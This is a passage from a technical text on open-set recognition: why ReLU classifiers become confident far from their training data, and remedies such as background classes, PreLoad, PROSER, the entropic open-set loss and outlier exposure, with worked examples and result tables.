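Every difference in slope is positive, so every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero and the score approaches 1. The qualifier "almost every" is needed because two classes tie for the steepest slope at some inputs. When the rows differ, these inputs have zero volume in the input space.

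The argument does not depend on the training data or the loss. More examples or a different loss can change which class the network becomes confident in and how far from the training data this happens, but it will still become confident in one class unless the condition on the rows fails.

### An example in one dimension

Suppose the input is a single number *x*, with training examples of class A near 1 and of class B near 3. The network has three hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, 2-x)$, $h_2 = \max(0, x-2)$ and $h_3 = \max(0, x-4)$, and its logits are $l_A = 2h_1$ and $l_B = 2h_2 - 1.5h_3$. The network's linear regions meet at 2 and 4. Above 4, $l_A$ is zero and $l_B$ equals $0.5x + 2$.

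| Input | Logit A | Logit B | Softmax score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 0.999 |
| 40 | 0 | 22 | 0.9999999997 |

The network is more confident at *x* = 40 than at *x* = 3, where it has training examples. The label it assigns far from the training data is also arbitrary. The unit $h_3$ is off for all the training examples, so its weight has no effect on the training loss. With a weight of −3 instead of −1.5, the network would give the same outputs for the training examples, but at *x* = 20 it would choose class A with a score of 0.999994.

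The exception occurs when the weight is −2. Both logits are then constant above 4, so the two rows of *V* are identical and the score of B stays at 0.982. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would have identical rows in all its outer regions, and they knew of no way to enforce this. Even identical rows would only stop the score from rising, and it could already be high, as it is in this example.

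Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant *T* before softmax. With *T* = 10, the score at *x* = 40 drops to 0.90, but the score at *x* = 400 is 0.999999998, because the slopes still differ after division and the gap between the logits still grows without limit. The scaling also lowers the score at *x* = 3, a genuine example of class B, from 0.88 to 0.55. A rejection threshold on the softmax score doesn't help either, because distant inputs eventually exceed any threshold below 1. In this example the maximum logit score fails too, since it rises from 2 at a training example to 22 at *x* = 40.

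### Networks that behave differently

Radial basis function networks, an older design, do become uncertain far away. Their logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples $x_i$:

$$l_k(x) = \sum_i w_{ki}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}$$

In a radial basis function network, all the basis functions are close to zero far from the training examples. The logits are then nearly equal, so each of the *K* classes has a score near 1/*K*. For any chosen tolerance, Hein and colleagues calculated a distance beyond which every score is within that tolerance of 1/*K*. High confidence far from the data therefore comes from applying softmax to logits that keep growing apart, not from softmax alone.

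Many recent networks replace the ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU, which the proof does not cover. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other, but a network can grow in both directions if some units have positive input weights and others negative ones. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3. For this reason, the outputs of 14 of them grew without limit on both sides of that range. These networks predicted a number rather than a class, but the result suggests that networks without the ReLU can also grow without limit.

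Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread, separately for each input, so multiplying the input by a thousand no longer multiplies everything that follows by a thousand. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without bound. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the output averaged over random starting weights stays bounded for every input.

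The guarantee depends on how the network is trained as well as on its design. Ziomek and colleagues also constructed networks with layer normalisation that fit the training data as well as possible but whose outputs have no common bound. In a classifier, even bounded logits can be far enough apart to give a softmax score close to 1.

### How far is far enough

The theorem does not specify how large α has to be. For each of 10,000 images of random noise, Hein and colleagues found the smallest α at which a network's largest softmax score reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for networks trained normally on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

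Most of the scaled inputs are not valid images because some of their pixel values exceed the maximum of 1. The researchers therefore reduced every value above 1 to 1 and tested the images again. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of them still had a score above 95%, depending on the dataset. At a factor of 8.1, this clipping leaves nearly nine in ten pixel values at the maximum, so the networks were confidently classifying almost blank pictures with scattered specks.

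That experiment shows that scaling can lead to confident errors on valid images, but the theorem does not imply this. Hein and colleagues note that arbitrarily high confidence requires an unbounded input space, whereas the pixel values of images are bounded. A handwritten letter is no further out than a digit in this sense, since both consist of pixels between black and white.

The theorem is more directly relevant to inputs with no fixed upper limit, such as time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies it to models that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a future date. In its experiments, predictions already reached their limiting behaviour at practical horizons, such as a few years after the last observation.

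For images, confidence often falls as inputs move away from the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of ImageNet objects. The predictions drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the share of each class in the training data, so confidence is usually low. The signal from unfamiliar inputs shrank in the later layers, until the networks' constant terms largely determined the output.

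Rocha and colleagues try to reconcile the two findings, partly by pointing out that softmax scores cannot grow without limit. This does not resolve the conflict for classifiers, because the theorem concerns the gaps between logits, which can grow while the scores stay below 1. A simpler explanation is that the two groups changed their inputs differently. Hein and colleagues multiplied pixel values without limit, while Kang and colleagues changed the content or style of pictures, and their theoretical analysis covers only inputs of length at most 1. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift towards low confidence, including images altered to fool the network. Most of their test images showed known classes in an unfamiliar form, so the drift is only indirect evidence about unknown classes.

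Unknown classes close to the known ones are a separate problem. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports that a bird species classifier built on DINOv2, a large pretrained network, accepted 16.3% of unknown inputs overall, but 44.2% of those with a softmax score of at least 0.9. These birds resemble the known species, which is enough to explain their high scores without any effect of distance from the training data.

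### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to lower confidence through training, using noise as artificial negative examples. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random values, then blurred them all and restored the contrast. In their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch is noise. The loss is

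$$\text{cross-entropy on known examples} + \lambda \cdot \text{average over noise } z \text{ of } \max_k \log S_k(z)$$

The second term is smallest when all classes have equal scores, so it trains the network to give equal scores on noise, much as the entropic open-set loss does with real negative examples.

A network can keep this loss low on the noise images it was trained on and still be confident on slightly different ones. The second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore searches around each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trains on that version instead. The search can change each pixel value by at most 0.3. It takes 40 small steps, each in a direction that raises the largest score. For testing, the researchers used a stronger search of 200 steps.

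The table gives the false positive rate of networks trained on CIFAR-10, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known test images.

| Inputs to reject | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| Classrooms | 66.7% | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |

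Both methods lowered the average top score on ordinary noise from 0.825 to the minimum of 0.100 without reducing accuracy on the known classes. They also helped greatly with house numbers. But on CIFAR-100, which contains the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, the false positive rate barely changed. The pattern was similar for networks trained on digits. ACET cut false positives on pictures of clothing from 12.1% to 0.3%, but on handwritten letters only from 37.4% to 31.3%. Some of those letters, such as "o" and "i", can look exactly like digits, so no method could reject them all without also rejecting digits.

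ACET made the scaling attack harder on most datasets, though not impossible. The median scaling factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. When the researchers clipped the scaled images to valid pixel values, the share scoring above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but half the images on SVHN still scored above 95%.

Later tests weakened the case for ACET as a defence against deliberate attack. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained ACET on CIFAR-10, with real photographs in place of noise, and tested it against a wider range of attacks. The retrained model had an AUROC of 0.993 on unmodified house numbers. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.01, the AUROC fell to 0.046, so nearly every altered house number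 received higher confidence than nearly every known image.

### Changing the network to get a guarantee

Since training alone cannot remove the problem, several researchers changed how the network computes its scores. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, added two density models, which estimate how common an input is among known images and among a large collection of other images. The final score is a weighted average of the softmax score and 1/*K*:

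$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{known}}(x)\, S_k(x) + p_{\text{other}}(x)\, \frac{1}{K}}{p_{\text{known}}(x) + p_{\text{other}}(x)}$$

Both densities are sums of bell curves, with wider curves for the other images. Far from the data, the narrower curves fall toward zero much faster, so the average tends to 1/*K* even when the softmax score is 1. The method is weaker nearer the data, where bell curves over pixels are too crude to distinguish kinds of photograph.

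Meinke and colleagues later replaced the densities with a second network that estimates the probability that an input is known. The weights in its last layer are all negative and ReLU features are never negative, so this probability falls towards zero as the features grow, and the final scores tend to 1/*K*. The guarantee requires the features to grow along the ray, which they did in every case the researchers checked. The combined system was 94.99% accurate on CIFAR-10, against 95.01% for a normally trained network.

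A Bayesian approach treats the network's weights as uncertain. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed that for two classes, doing this in the last layer alone is enough to limit confidence. The method divides the gap between the logits by a measure of the gap's uncertainty. Far from the training data, both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio levels off and confidence stays below a limit smaller than 1, though that limit can still be high. In another 2020 paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, they added infinitely many ReLU features, which make the uncertainty grow faster than the gap, so the scores approach uniform.

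Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, kept ordinary training and added one class for inputs to reject. An ordinary background class has a logit of the same form as the others, so far from the data its slope may or may not be the steepest. Their method, PreLoad, squares the features first:

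$$l_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j F_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad \text{all } w_j > 0$$

As the features grow, the known logits grow at most linearly, while the extra logit grows quadratically. For any network, this prevents a known class's score from approaching 1 as the input moves away along a ray. For ReLU networks, under a condition similar to the one on identical rows, the extra class ends up with the highest score along almost every ray.

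In the one-dimensional example, suppose each $w_j$ is 0.1 and *b* is −5. At *x* = 3, the extra logit is −4.9 and has almost no effect. At *x* = 10, it is 5 and class B's logit is 7. The extra logit lowers class B's score from 0.999 to 0.88, but the network still accepts the input as class B. At *x* = 20, the extra logit is 53 and class B's is 12, so the network rejects the input. The guarantee covers only inputs far enough along the ray, which excludes *x* = 10 in this network.

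Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 random photographs to make it useful nearer the training data. They compared it with a normally trained network and with an ordinary background class trained on the same photographs. The distant inputs were noise images multiplied by 10,000. The table again gives false positive rates at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

| Known classes | Inputs to reject | Normal training | Ordinary background class | PreLoad |
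|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Distant noise | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58.8% | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Distant noise | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| MNIST | Distant noise | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | Letters | 32.1% | 17.0% | 29.7% |

PreLoad rejected all the distant noise on every dataset. The ordinary background class was unreliable. Its 20% false positive rate is an average over five runs with a standard error of 20 points, which would result if one run accepted all the noise and the other four accepted none. Training for uniform scores on the same photographs left the false positive rate on distant noise at 100% for both CIFAR datasets.

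Squaring the features did not help reject nearby classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, both kinds of extra class roughly halved the false positives from CIFAR-100, so the improvement came from the training photographs rather than from the guarantee. With CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 unknown, neither helped, and on letters PreLoad did worse than the ordinary background class. Another method, which fits bell curves to the deep features of a normally trained network, also rejected all the distant noise, but when CIFAR-10 was known it accepted 71.0% of CIFAR-100 images, more than the normally trained network with its plain softmax score.

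## Adding the background data as an extra class

The most direct remedy for a classifier with no output for "none of these" is to add one, as Rashid and colleagues did with the ordinary background class they used for comparison. The oldest version of this idea does not require examples of things to reject.

### A constant in the denominator

The extra logit that Matan and colleagues introduced in 1990 adds a constant to the sum that softmax divides by. If that logit is α, as in the account by Dhamija and colleagues, the score becomes

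$$S_c(x) = \frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{e^{\alpha} + \sum_{c'} e^{l_{c'}(x)}}$$

The constant hardly changes the sum when one known logit is far above α, but when all of them are far below α, the constant makes up most of the sum and lowers every known score. The table shows this for three known classes and α = 3.

| Logits | Top score, plain softmax | Top score with the constant | Share of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
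| 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.007 |
| 1, −5, −6 | 0.997 | 0.119 | 0.880 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.415 | 0.069 | 0.835 |

Plain softmax gives the first two inputs the same score, but the constant separates them.

The constant also affects training. If the second row belongs to a training example whose correct class has the logit of 1, its loss is 0.003 with plain softmax and 2.13 with the constant, so training has to raise the correct logit well above α. But α is the same for every input, so a letter with logits of 8, 2 and 1 still scores 0.990.

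### A learned extra output

Dhamija and colleagues describe the background class as an extension of this idea, in which the network learns a suitable α for each input. A classifier for *K* known classes gets one more output, with its own weights and bias:

$$l_{K+1}(x) = w_{K+1} \cdot F(x) + b_{K+1}$$

Softmax now runs over all *K* + 1 logits, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy with one-hot targets, which are 1 for the correct output and 0 for the rest. The target for a handwritten 3 is 1 at the "3" output, and the target for any letter is 1 at the extra output.

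Negative examples usually outnumber the examples of any single known class. To offset this, Palechor and colleagues multiply the loss of each example by a class weight,

$$w_c = \frac{N}{C \, N_c}$$

where *N* is the number of training examples, $N_c$ the number in class *c*, and *C* = *K* + 1. In one of their ImageNet tests, 116 dog classes have about 1,000 training images each, while the background class has 69,680. A dog image then has a weight of about 1.59 and a negative image 0.023, so it takes about 70 negative images to count as much as one dog image. The background class supplies 37% of the images but only 1/117 of the total weight.

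### What the scores estimate

At the lowest possible loss, the scores equal the weighted share of each class among training examples that look like the input. If $p_c(x)$ measures how common inputs like *x* are within class *c*, then

$$S_c(x) = \frac{w_c N_c \, p_c(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+1} w_j N_j \, p_j(x)}$$

Without weights, the background score is the probability that an input is negative, given that it is known or negative and that the training proportions hold. This improves on plain softmax, whose probabilities are all conditional on the input being known. With the weights above, $w_j N_j$ is the same for every class and cancels, so class size no longer affects the score.

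The weights keep a huge background class from absorbing known inputs, but they also raise the score of a known class on any negative input that resembles it and is rare among the negatives. Suppose the training data contain the same number of examples of each of ten digits and 26 letters, and a handwritten "l" looks exactly like a "1". Without weights, half of these strokes are digits and half are letters, so the ideal scores are 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for the background class. With weights, the two classes count equally in total, and the strokes make up all of class "1" but only 1/26 of the background class, so the ideal scores become 0.963 and 0.037.

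When an input is unlike every training example, known or negative, all the terms $p_j(x)$ are practically zero and the formula reduces to 0/0. As with plain softmax, the loss sets no target for such an input, so the network may give a high score to either the background class or "7".

Using a background class therefore assumes that a network that gives negative training examples a background score close to 1 will also score every unknown input higher as background than as any known class. Dhamija and colleagues, who state this assumption formally, point out that it is true by construction for most academic detection datasets but may fail in the real world, where the things to reject have almost unlimited variety. As of 2018, they knew of no formal test of a background class on unknown classes.

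### One region for all negative examples

The extra output has a single weight vector. It has the highest logit wherever

$$(w_{K+1} - w_c) \cdot F(x) + b_{K+1} - b_c > 0 \quad \text{for every known class } c$$

Each inequality divides the feature space with a flat boundary and keeps one side. The remaining region is convex, so if it contains the features of an O and an X, it also contains every point between them. The classifier would label a digit as background if its features fell between the two.

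To fit the training data, the network must map all the letters to this one region, however different they look and however much each resembles a digit. An O looks almost the same as a 0, yet it has the same target as an X. A deep network can often learn this mapping for its training letters, but Dhamija and colleagues suspect that doing so uses capacity on features specific to the negative classes. An unfamiliar character will reach the background region reliably only if it shares those features.

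Li and colleagues (2026) describe the limiting case, neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge to a single point late in training. They analyse a loss that averages within each class and then across classes, which is algebraically the same as Palechor's weighting. In an idealised network with features and weight vectors of length 1, this loss is lowest when every class occupies one point and the angles between classes are equal and as large as possible.

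For ten digits and a background class, those angles would be 95.7 degrees, and the letters O and X would be equally far from the digit 0. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 came close to the predicted arrangement even when the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, while an unweighted loss gave less even angles as the imbalance grew. But these were ordinary classes, and a background class made up of many kinds of object is probably much harder to compress to a point.

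Dhamija and colleagues repeated their LeNet++ plot with Latin letters as the background class. Most of the Devanagari characters, which served as unknown inputs, now fell in the background region, a clear improvement on the network trained without letters. Many others still overlapped the digits. Some of these lay near the origin, where scores are low and a threshold can reject them. Others lay far out among the digits next to the background region and had high scores for those digits, so a good threshold was still hard to find. Two-dimensional features may exaggerate the overlap here too, since a plane leaves little room for an eleventh class.

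### Several extra outputs

If one region is too restrictive, a network can have several. Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, proposed a method called PROSER that adds a number of extra outputs, or placeholders, and uses only the largest of their logits:

$$l_{K+1}(x) = \max_{j} \; \hat{w}_j \cdot F(x)$$

An input now counts as background if any placeholder scores higher than every known class. The background region is a union of convex pieces, which can lie in different parts of the feature space with known classes between them.

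PROSER fine-tunes a trained classifier and needs no real negative examples. Its loss has two terms for each known example. The first is ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps the correct class on top. The second removes the correct class from the outputs and makes the placeholder the target among those that remain, which trains the placeholder to rank second. On a handwritten 3, for instance, the logits might be 6 for "3", 4 for the placeholder and 2 for the next-highest digit. Zhou and colleagues reason that no known class is correct for an unknown input, so the placeholder should rank first. The placeholder then works as a threshold that adapts to the input.

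This reasoning fails when an unknown input has the features of a known class, because the network treats that class as the correct one. PROSER also trains the placeholders on artificial negatives made by mixing the hidden features of two known examples. Zhou and colleagues then use known validation images to measure how far the top known logit exceeds the top placeholder logit, and add a bias to bring the two to a similar level.

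Li and colleagues analysed extra outputs that have no training examples. Such an output appears in the loss only through the softmax denominator, so training can only push its logit down. Their theorem for cross-entropy shows that as the loss approaches its minimum, the weight vectors of all the extra outputs coincide and become perpendicular to those of the known classes, while the bias terms push the extra outputs' logits down without limit. The known classes end up arranged as if the extra outputs did not exist.

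The direction is perpendicular because the known classes point symmetrically in all directions of their own subspace, so no vector within it points away from all of them. A vector perpendicular to that subspace at least has no overlap with any of them.

So adding empty outputs, however many, does not permanently reserve space for unknown classes. The theorem does not cover PROSER, whose placeholders have explicit targets, but it implies that any benefit of PROSER must come from those targets and the artificial negatives. Whether several placeholders stay apart depends on how much their assigned examples differ.

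### Two ways to use the scores

An engineer can use either the known-class scores or the background score to decide whether to reject an input. Palechor and colleagues use only the largest known-class score. The background score still affects the decision because all the scores add up to 1, so a background score of 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for any digit. With this rule, the network can also be compared directly with networks that have no background class.

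The alternative is to reject an input when its background score is too high. The two rules can disagree:

| Input | Score for "4" | Score for "9" | Background score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged digit | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Letter resembling a 4 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

A threshold of 0.52 on the known scores accepts the letter and rejects the digit. A rule that rejects inputs with background scores above 0.3 rejects the letter and accepts the digit. The background score better indicates whether an input is known, but the largest known score also reflects whether the label is likely to be right. Neither rule is best in every case, because the correct classification rate counts only known inputs that are both accepted and labelled correctly.

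The simplest rule rejects an input if the background score is the highest of the *K* + 1 scores. It needs no threshold, and here it accepts both inputs. But its strictness depends on the class weights used in training. In the earlier example, weighting turned an even split between "1" and background into 0.963 against 0.037. The rule also gives a single pair of CCR and FPR values instead of a curve.

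### Object detectors

The background class is most common in object detection, where a system draws boxes around objects and names them. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN classify each proposed region as one of the known classes or as background. The background examples are regions without a labelled object, so they include unlabelled objects as well as grass and sky. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, reviewed how object detectors handle objects outside their known classes.

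Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, note that many unknown objects therefore enter training as background. Detectors still make confident mistakes on unknown objects, although having seen some of those classes as negative examples should help. In the 2020 paper's sample pictures of elephants, clocks and tools, a Faster R-CNN trained on the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC dataset, which include none of these objects, reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93.

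Dhamija and colleagues found that, in detectors of this kind, the background score exceeds the correct class's score even for known objects. These detectors therefore apply a threshold to each known class's score separately, instead of rejecting a region whenever background scores highest. The optimum described above suggests one reason for the high background scores, which is that background regions are far more common than objects, and without class weights that raises the background score everywhere.

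Other designs have no background output. RetinaNet scores each known class independently, so all the scores can be low at once. It still reported a cow with a score of 0.77 on the same kind of picture. Detectors in the YOLO family first estimate whether a region contains a known object, but that estimate is also high for many unknown objects.

*Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (Sarkar, Chudasama and colleagues, 2024) measures how much unknown objects degrade detection. It tests detectors on 5,000 VOC images, then adds COCO images that contain none of the known classes and so can only add false detections. The table gives the mean average precision for known classes, which summarizes how many detections are correct across thresholds, with 100 as a perfect result. The last column gives the number of unknown objects labelled as a known class per added image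 in the largest test.

| Detector | VOC only | 5,000 images added | 10,000 added | 20,000 added | False known labels per added image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 80.1 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 2.4 |
| PROSER | 79.7 | 73.6 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 2.1 |
| OpenDet | 80.0 | 75.6 | 71.4 | 65.6 | 1.6 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 78.1 | 73.5 | 69.4 | 64.3 | 1.4 |

Faster R-CNN, which has a background class, produced more than two false labels per image, and its precision fell by 16 points. PROSER's placeholders removed about a seventh of the false labels, but precision fell just as much. Confident errors reduce average precision most, so the placeholders probably removed mainly low-confidence errors.

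OpenDet, which learns to estimate the probability that an object is unknown, did better on both measures. Sarkar and colleagues built on it by aligning the features of each known class with a text representation of its name. This gave the fewest false labels but slightly lower precision than OpenDet.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) sorted unknown objects by their similarity to the training classes. For a detector trained on VOC, the near group included foxes, zebras and leopards. Detectors mistook near objects for known ones most often and distant objects least often, but they ignored most unknown objects altogether. In an older benchmark that the paper examined, a Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes returned no detection above its threshold in 59% of the images from one collection and 45% of those from another.

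A detector that only has to name known objects should ignore everything else, and training with a background class works well for this when the other objects are unlike the known ones. But Montoya and colleagues stress that when a vehicle has to avoid obstacles, ignoring an unknown object can be as dangerous as mislabelling it. Making a detector report unknown objects is harder because training has taught it to treat them as background. In *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), a detector's confidence differed by 0.405 between known and unknown objects, but only by 0.126 between unknown objects and background.

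Detectors also have many chances to mistake an unknown object for a known one. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Beyond Proposals* that a detector usually places many overlapping boxes on one object and judges each separately, so it may call some of them known and others unknown. They grouped the boxes and made one decision per group, using features from a large pretrained network. On bird species, this step alone raised OpenDet's average precision for unknown birds from 27.0 to 33.8, with no loss on known ones. A change in training raised it further, to 40.5. Traffic signs remained much harder, with the full method reaching 51.3 on known signs but only 13.0 on unknown ones.

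## The entropic open-set loss

A network trained with a background class has to map every negative example to one region of its feature space, even a letter that closely resembles a digit. The entropic open-set (EOS) loss, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced in 2018, drops the background output and trains the network to give every known class the same score on a negative example. The reasoning is that if an input belongs to none of the known classes, there is no basis for favouring one over another.

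### Equal targets for negative examples

For *K* known classes, the loss on a training example *x* is

$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log S_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } c \\ -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log S_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is negative} \end{cases}$$

The first line is ordinary cross-entropy. Palechor and colleagues write the second as a cross-entropy too, with a target of 1/*K* for every class. If the known classes are the ten digits, a handwritten 3 has a target of 1 for "3" and 0 for the other digits, while a letter has a target of 0.1 for each digit. Only the targets change, so the loss is easy to add to existing software. The machine learning toolkit Ludwig has a ready-made version, documented in its *Open-Set Recognition*, which requires the training data to give negative examples their own label.

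On a negative example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the geometric mean of the scores. The *K* scores add up to 1, so their ordinary mean is always 1/*K*. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean and equals it only when all the numbers are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when every score is 1/*K*. Its minimum is log *K*, so with ten classes the best possible loss on a letter is 2.30.

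Writing the loss in terms of logits gives its gradient:

$$J_E = \log \sum_{c'} e^{l_{c'}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'} l_{c'}, \qquad \frac{\partial J_E}{\partial l_c} = S_c - \frac{1}{K}$$

For a negative example, training lowers each logit whose score is above 1/*K* and raises each one whose score is below it. The table shows this for ten known classes, with nine of the logits at 0.

| Largest logit | Its score | Loss | Gradient on the largest logit | Gradient on each other logit |
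|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.36 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 3.75 | 0.76 | −0.08 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 18.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The last row shows why the loss is not simply negative entropy, although both are lowest when the scores are equal. With a largest logit of 20, the gradient of entropy on that logit is less than a millionth, because entropy hardly changes when one score is almost exactly 1. A network trained to maximise entropy would therefore barely correct its most confident errors, whereas the EOS loss has its largest gradient on those errors.

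Because softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, the loss does not directly limit the maximum logit score of a negative example.

The targets are also equal no matter how closely an unknown input resembles one of the classes. An O looks much more like a 0 than like a 1, but the network has to give both digits the same score. Splitting the score evenly between two plausible digits does not minimize the loss, which is still 16.7 with two logits at 20 and eight at 0.

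### Why negative examples get short feature vectors

Dhamija and colleagues proved that, in a network whose last layer has no bias terms, the loss on a negative example is at its minimum when the deep feature F(x) is the zero vector. Each logit in such a network is the product of the class's weight vector and the deep feature, $l_c = w_c \cdot F(x)$. A zero feature therefore makes all the logits zero and all the scores equal, which minimizes the loss. With biases, the logits at the zero vector equal the biases, which may differ.

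The gradient indicates how training gets there. Without biases, moving the deep feature a small step down the gradient changes its length in proportion to

$$-\sum_c \left(S_c - \frac{1}{K}\right) l_c$$

Classes with higher logits have higher scores, so this quantity is negative whenever the logits differ. With a largest logit of 4 and the rest at 0, it is about −3. Each small step therefore shortens the feature vector as well as evening out the scores.

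But the zero vector is not always the only minimum. The scores are equal whenever F(x) has the same product with every weight vector, which for ten classes amounts to nine linear conditions. In LeNet++, whose deep feature has two numbers, the zero vector is the only solution unless the tips of all ten weight vectors lie on one straight line. Dhamija and colleagues also used a larger network, ResNet-18, whose deep feature has 1,024 numbers. Nine conditions leave at least 1,015 dimensions in which a feature vector can have any length without affecting the loss. The gradient has no component in those directions, so the loss does not shorten the vector along them.

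These long solutions are unstable. Suppose the weight vectors have length 1 and a feature vector of length 100 is perpendicular to all of them. Turning the feature vector three degrees towards one class, with the other logits unchanged, gives that class a logit of 5.2 and a score of 0.95. The same turn with a feature vector of length 1 gives a score of 0.105. Dhamija and colleagues therefore wanted a more stable solution, and their objectosphere loss adds a penalty on feature length.

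### The same loss in anomaly detection

Research on anomaly detection had already produced nearly the same loss. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) penalised a network for giving unequal scores to inputs it should reject, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the scores were from equal. This divergence equals the EOS loss on a negative example minus the constant log *K*, so the two have identical gradients. Because nobody can collect every kind of input to reject, they trained a second network to generate artificial ones close to the known data.

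Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept this loss but used large collections of real data. For a classifier, outlier exposure minimises

$$\underset{\text{known } (x,\,y)}{\text{average}} \left[-\log S_y(x)\right] + \lambda \cdot \underset{\text{negative } x}{\text{average}} \left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \log S_c(x)\right]$$

Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. Outlier exposure averages the loss over known and negative examples separately, so adding negative examples does not increase their total weight. The EOS loss, as Dhamija and colleagues implemented it, gives every example a weight of 1. This is equivalent to outlier exposure with λ equal to the number of negative examples divided by the number of known ones. In the three ImageNet tests that Palechor and colleagues designed, that ratio is 0.60, 1.10 and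 0.64, not far from the values Hendrycks and colleagues chose. Van den Bergh and colleagues treat the two losses as essentially equivalent apart from the weighting.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained existing classifiers further with the new loss, for ten passes through the data with images and two with text. For small images, they took negative examples from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection, excluding images that also appear in CIFAR. They typically used about 1% of the collection. For larger images, they used ImageNet's roughly 22,000 classes except the 1,000 used in the recognition contest, and for text they used sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows the AUROC of the largest softmax score, averaged over several test datasets not used in training.

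| Known classes | Negative examples | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Tiny Images | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet-22K | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365, 365 kinds of scene | ImageNet-22K | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | Wikipedia | 0.827 | 0.977 |
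| Questions, 50 types | Wikipedia | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews, 2 sentiments | Wikipedia | 0.616 | 0.893 |

On CIFAR-10, a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of unknown inputs also rejected 34.9% of known inputs before the extra training and 9.5% after it.

These averages include inputs very different from the known classes, such as random noise and close-up textures. The test datasets were separate from the negative examples, but the negative examples were a broad sample of web photographs and probably included scenes and surfaces like those in the tests. The results are therefore better evidence about rejecting unrelated inputs than about rejecting unknown classes that resemble the known ones.

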